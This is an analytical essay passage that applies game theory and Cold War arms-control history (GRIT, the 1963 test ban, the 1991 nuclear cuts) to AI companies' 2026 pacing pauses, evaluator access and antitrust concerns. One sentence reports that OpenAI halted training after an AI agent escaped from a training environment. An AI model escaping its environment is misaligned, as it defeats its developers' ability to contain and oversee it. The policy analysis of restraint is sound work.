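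Washington also has less to withhold from China than it had from the Soviet Union in the 1980s, when it could refuse to sign a treaty that Gorbachev badly wanted. It already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it could only threaten to tighten those limits or offer to relax them if China corrected a lapse. China could likewise use its rare earth exports as leverage.

The biological case supports safeguards more strongly than it supports pauses. A government whose developers block help with making pathogens is in a similar position to Nixon in 1969, because removing the safeguard would not give it a useful weapon. A country that pauses training gives up something it believes is valuable, and nuclear deterrence may not make up for the loss.

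Treaty law would cover only part of the problem because it governs states. A rival company cannot invoke Article 60 when Anthropic or OpenAI changes its safety policy. If a Chinese or American company broke a rule that its government had agreed to, the other government would first have to show that the state had directed the company or failed in its duty to control it.

Article 60 allows governments that sign an AI treaty to write their own rules for violations. They could agree in advance that a late report suspends the exchange of technical data but not the cap on training runs, and that an unexplained training run above the cap allows the other side to restart its research. They could also set a deadline for an accused country to open a disputed site. When Reagan's advisers met in July 1988, they had known about the radar for about five years and still had no response ready.

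## Starting or restoring restraint through first steps and matching

Protests and agreed penalties can help maintain an agreement, but they don't help two rivals that have both already dropped their restraints. Two strict tit-for-tat players in that position keep defecting, and each earns 1 point a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. To break the cycle, one side has to hold back while the other is still defecting.

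A government trying to end a race with a rival has to hold back for two rounds in a row. If it keeps to a cap on training runs for only one round and then returns to tit-for-tat, the rival copies that restraint in the next round while the government copies the rival's earlier defection, and the two go on alternating. If it keeps to the cap for a second round, the rival's first cooperative move meets another one. The government then collects 0 points once and 3 in every later round, which is worth 27 at δ = 0.9, compared with 10 for continuing to race. If the rival never responds and the government gives up after two rounds, its total is worth 8.1. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a response is more than about 10%.

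The first government needs much better odds of a response when restraining alone is dangerous. If S were −4 instead of 0, it would need a 42% chance of a response. A small first step limits the danger of restraining alone.

### Osgood's procedure

The American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a procedure in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government that follows it does five things:

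1. It declares publicly that it wants to reduce tension.
2. It announces a small step and a date, and invites the other side to respond with a step of its own, without making the first step depend on the response.
3. It carries out the step on schedule, where the other side can see it.
4. It continues with more small steps for a while, even if nothing comes back.
5. It takes larger steps if the other side responds.

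The government keeps enough weapons to defend itself throughout. Osgood thought a secure nuclear deterrent made small concessions safe, because the other side could not turn them into a decisive advantage.

| Situation | Tit-for-tat | GRIT |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides are defecting | Defects | Takes a small, announced step |
| The other side responds | Cooperates | Takes a larger step |
| The other side does nothing | Defects | Continues with small steps for a limited time |
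| The other side takes advantage | Defects | Retaliates just enough to restore the earlier position, then invites restraint again |

An untrustworthy government can easily match a small step and cheat later, when more is at stake, as Kydd's work on costly signals implies. Osgood addressed this weakness by making the steps grow, so that a government that is only pretending to cooperate has to give up more each time. In 1978, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed laboratory tests of GRIT's components and found broad support for them, though students playing for small sums are a weak guide to how governments behave.

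### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy tried something close to GRIT. In a speech at American University, he asked Americans to re-examine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He added that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban.

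Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within days Moscow dropped its objection to UN observers in Yemen, and Washington dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation. Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals. On July 2 Khrushchev offered to accept a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on July 25, after ten days of talks. The exchange continued into the following spring, when President Johnson and Khrushchev announced parallel cuts in the production of nuclear material for weapons.

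The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called this "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article. He argued that the gestures first improved the atmosphere, which then made negotiation possible. He also recognized that most of them required little sacrifice. The United States had just completed a large series of atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union probably had little further use for the bombers. Etzioni saw this as part of the gestures' appeal, since symbolic steps could reduce tension without endangering anyone.

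Critics point to other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months earlier. Khrushchev was also falling out with China, and Soviet talks with the Chinese collapsed in Moscow in the same weeks that the test-ban talks succeeded. The United States and Britain had already offered a similar partial ban in August 1962, so the speech may have affected the treaty's timing more than its contents. Khrushchev did tell the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that it was the best speech by any American president since Roosevelt. The speech probably helped, but we can't tell how much from a single case with so many causes.

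The treaty also banned only tests that each side could detect from outside, so it avoided the suspicion of hidden underground tests that had weakened the 1958–61 moratorium. Kennedy kept the ability to retaliate, promising the Senate that American laboratories would stay ready to resume atmospheric testing. But the restraint did not spread to the rest of the arms race. The United States set off more nuclear explosions after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground.

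### The nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. In January 1992 Bush and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of an independent Russia, each announced more cuts.

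Speed was the main advantage. The two countries had spent nine years negotiating the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed in July 1991. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, thousands of short-range Soviet warheads were in republics about to become independent. Russia had moved them to its own territory by May 1992, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete.

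These steps cut far deeper than those of 1963, but neither side could verify the other's cuts. Outside estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000 warheads, and Moscow never published a baseline for measuring its progress. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not fully kept its promises, particularly on ground-launched weapons. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the cuts had been a goodwill gesture and created no obligation. The State Department later repeated the accusation. The American pledge may not last either, because Congress has funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines.

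The dispute did not undo most of the cuts, probably because both militaries already wanted to get rid of many of these weapons. After German reunification, short-range American missiles in Europe had few useful targets, and the Soviet leadership feared losing control of its own warheads. Matching without verification is therefore most reliable when each side would be content to have taken its own step even if the other cheated. A pause in AI training doesn't meet that condition unless the company that pauses is worried about its own model.

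### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's answer

The AI companies' offers of 2026 began with a request to the US government. In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition for an international means of slowing AI development. Its website lists 1,171 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. They asked the government to support work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but none promised to slow down in the meantime. One signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

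OpenAI made the first sacrifice in August. It halted some reinforcement learning (training by reward, after a model's basic training on text) for two weeks. It also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. When it announced this on August 18, a significant number of research jobs were still waiting for stronger security. The company had never before paused parts of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

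OpenAI's two-week pause did not quite follow GRIT, because OpenAI announced it only after taking it and did not invite anyone to match it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also called for a halt at the Critical level, so the pause partly fulfilled an earlier commitment. But a rival could at least see that OpenAI would accept a delay.

Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported its reply that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary. That may have been true, and a company that thinks its safeguards are sufficient has no safety reason to stop. Outsiders, however, cannot distinguish a justified refusal to match from an opportunistic one. OpenAI's own restraint was also limited, as it released GPT-6 Astra sixteen days after announcing the pause.

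### September's exchange of promises

Three days after the release, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes him alongside Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult.

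*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a public exchange that took nine hours on September 12. At 10 a.m. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that Chinese state media attacked. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening but said the details still needed work.

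Only Altman's answer contained a specific promise. Amodei had asked developers to let independent evaluators work inside their offices with much the same access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that evaluators at Anthropic get a badge, a desk and a work laptop and are free to publish their findings. Altman called this a great idea, said OpenAI would do the same and promised more details soon.

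This was the closest the companies came to Osgood's procedure. One company announced a definite step and invited the others to match it, and a rival accepted within hours. The step is easy to check, because evaluators with a right to publish can report whether they have the access. It doesn't slow anyone down, but it could make later promises about speed believable, since an evaluator in the building could see whether a training run had stopped.

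Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China had joined in. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman also expected the shift toward safety to have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American companies.

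### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a pact to delay better products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four largest American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, so a safety motive is a weak defense for an agreement not to compete.

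Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors talk about safety, and wrote that governments did not need to take part in the talks. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The consumers want triple damages and an injunction. Their complaint contains no leaked documents. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the response as an acceptance, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It does not allege that the safety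 concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs would still have to prove an agreement, and American courts don't infer one merely because rivals behave alike. This gives GRIT a legal advantage over a negotiated pause. A company that delays a model for its own reasons, whatever its rivals do, hasn't agreed to anything, while a promise to slow down if others do looks much more like a contract offer. The advantage shrinks if the company openly invites rivals to match it, because plaintiffs can use the invitation as evidence of an agreement. Sharing test methods or incident reports is legally safer for companies than agreeing on a common pace of development.

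Governments could remove most of this risk. Congress has previously protected companies that coordinated under government-sponsored agreements, for example through the Defense Production Act. This would be harder in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors is for sustainability standards.

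### The testing deal that failed

Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had come close to a more formal exchange, a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's models. The Information first reported this in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Each company would have accessed the other's commercial models through its developer interface. The terms excluded unreleased models, and both companies promised not to keep the other's data.

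OpenAI and Anthropic's talks about testing each other's AI got as far as contracts before the companies abandoned them "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted by Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan suspects that each company feared revealing its weaknesses to the competitor best able to exploit them, and feared that the competitor could use its model's answers for distillation. These fears are less convincing given the reported terms, because paying customers already had access to the same models. Liability is a better explanation. Musk, who had proposed something similar, said that a laboratory that released a model after a rival's warning would face "enormous" liability. That risk would have made the warnings effective, but it also gave each company's lawyers a reason to avoid receiving them.

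Nobody outside the two companies knows which one withdrew or why, so the failure is little evidence of whether either can be trusted. It also came before the public promises of September, and neither company broke its word by not signing. But the exchange would have been mutual and checkable, and would have required fairly little of either company. If two companies that both favor cooperation couldn't finish this agreement, a shared limit on training will be much harder to agree on.

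### The steps of November and December

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company later said it had done so "at a real competitive cost".

On November 30 Amodei disclosed in a second essay that Anthropic had itself delayed the pretraining (the basic training on text) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) covered the essay for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Amodei Declares That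 Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter on that post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up about half of it. Amodei thinks American companies usually lead China by six to twelve months at most, and the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. Anthropic did not make the delay depend on its rivals or present it as a response to OpenAI's pauses, so both companies had held back without either claiming to match the other.

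The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities, and that no developer pass a limit without showing that its safeguards are sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Constantin points out that they didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

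OpenAI had been calling for common measurements and incident reports since September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Pachocki had just suggested that each laboratory individually adopt common limits, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. OpenAI favored basing the limits on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki had also just published the history of OpenAI's scores.

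Anthropic answered within two weeks. On December 4 its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Laboratories rarely share such curves, and OpenAI had disclosed its own without demanding anything in return. But Kaplan thought the measure had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining, so a developer could stay within a limit on perplexity while making its model far more capable through reinforcement learning.

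### Which steps were costly and which were matched

| Step | Cost to the company | Can outsiders check it? | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July statement | Almost none | It contains no promise to check | Staff at several companies signed |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, with more work on hold | Barely | Anthropic said its safeguards made one unnecessary |
| Anthropic's access for evaluators | Exposure of secrets and mistakes | Yes, if the evaluators publish | Altman promised the same within hours |
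| OpenAI's September pause | Delay to its most capable models | Barely | Nobody claimed to match it |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least six weeks | Partly, from later release dates | Announced only on November 30 |
| OpenAI's published perplexity scores | Some research information | Only with access to the models | Anthropic published its own |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | None until someone sets a limit | Not yet | Kaplan took up the measure and listed its drawbacks |

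The companies matched each other's openness more readily than each other's delays. In 1963, the two governments likewise began by exchanging gestures that required little sacrifice, and within weeks these led to a treaty with a precise, checkable rule. The AI companies don't have such a rule yet. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, but that getting every frontier developer to agree on one was proving hard.

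Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI did less in public. Hassabis and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay without committing to anything, so rivals have no promise to rely on or to accuse them of breaking. No laboratory seems to have accused another of breaking a pacing promise in these months. This is weak evidence that the laboratories kept their promises, because most of the promises were too vague to break.

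Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of not acting responsibly. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the two companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that the campaign was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favor the companies they are supposed to restrain.

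### Publicity, or an advantage for the leader

Sacks's suspicion has some basis. A limit that applies to everyone tends to preserve the current ranking, so it suits whoever is ahead. Compulsory testing adds a fixed cost that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, as Ehsan notes. The executives also spoke up 51 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

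Some of the companies' choices fit this reading badly. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. In his second essay, Amodei asks for federal rules that would leave states free to go further, and insists that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions. A company that mainly wanted protection from regulators and competitors would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits. But these are positions in an essay, and Bores argues that lobbying records are better evidence.

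A first step can work even if the motives behind it are selfish. Khrushchev probably gave up bombers he no longer needed, and the exchange still helped produce a treaty. A step matters to a rival if it requires enough sacrifice, or is easy enough to check, to show how the company will behave later. By that standard, Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's pauses deserve some credit, even if both companies also enjoyed the publicity. OpenAI's November 30 proposal deserves little credit until the company names a limit and observes it.

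Amodei relies on what he calls the Race to the Top rather than on reciprocity. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This can spread a safeguard without agreement or trust between rivals. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which encourages others to race too, and that the standard at the "top" is still far too low. The mechanism also works best for practices that attract staff or customers, and a long pause may not attract either.

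### A first step that others could check

A laboratory that wanted to follow Osgood more closely could announce in advance that it would pause its next large training run for a month from a certain date. Evaluators with employee-like access could confirm that the run had stopped. The laboratory could also say that it would decide on further steps after seeing how the industry responded. A month is short enough that the laboratory could absorb the delay if nobody matched it. It should take legal advice on the wording, but a delay that doesn't depend on anyone else is easier to defend than a joint one.

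Steps among American companies still wouldn't restrain China. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. The project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

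This resembles GRIT, since the United States would move first, invite a response and keep the ability to race. But the first step is much larger than Osgood had in mind, and a country that stops all its research risks far more than one that stops testing bombs just after completing a series of tests. Bessent's position has the opposite flaw, because if Washington won't slow down until Beijing does, and Beijing takes the same view, neither will ever start. A confirmed delay of a few weeks at one or two American laboratories would risk little of the US lead and would give Chinese officials an action to examine as well as essays.
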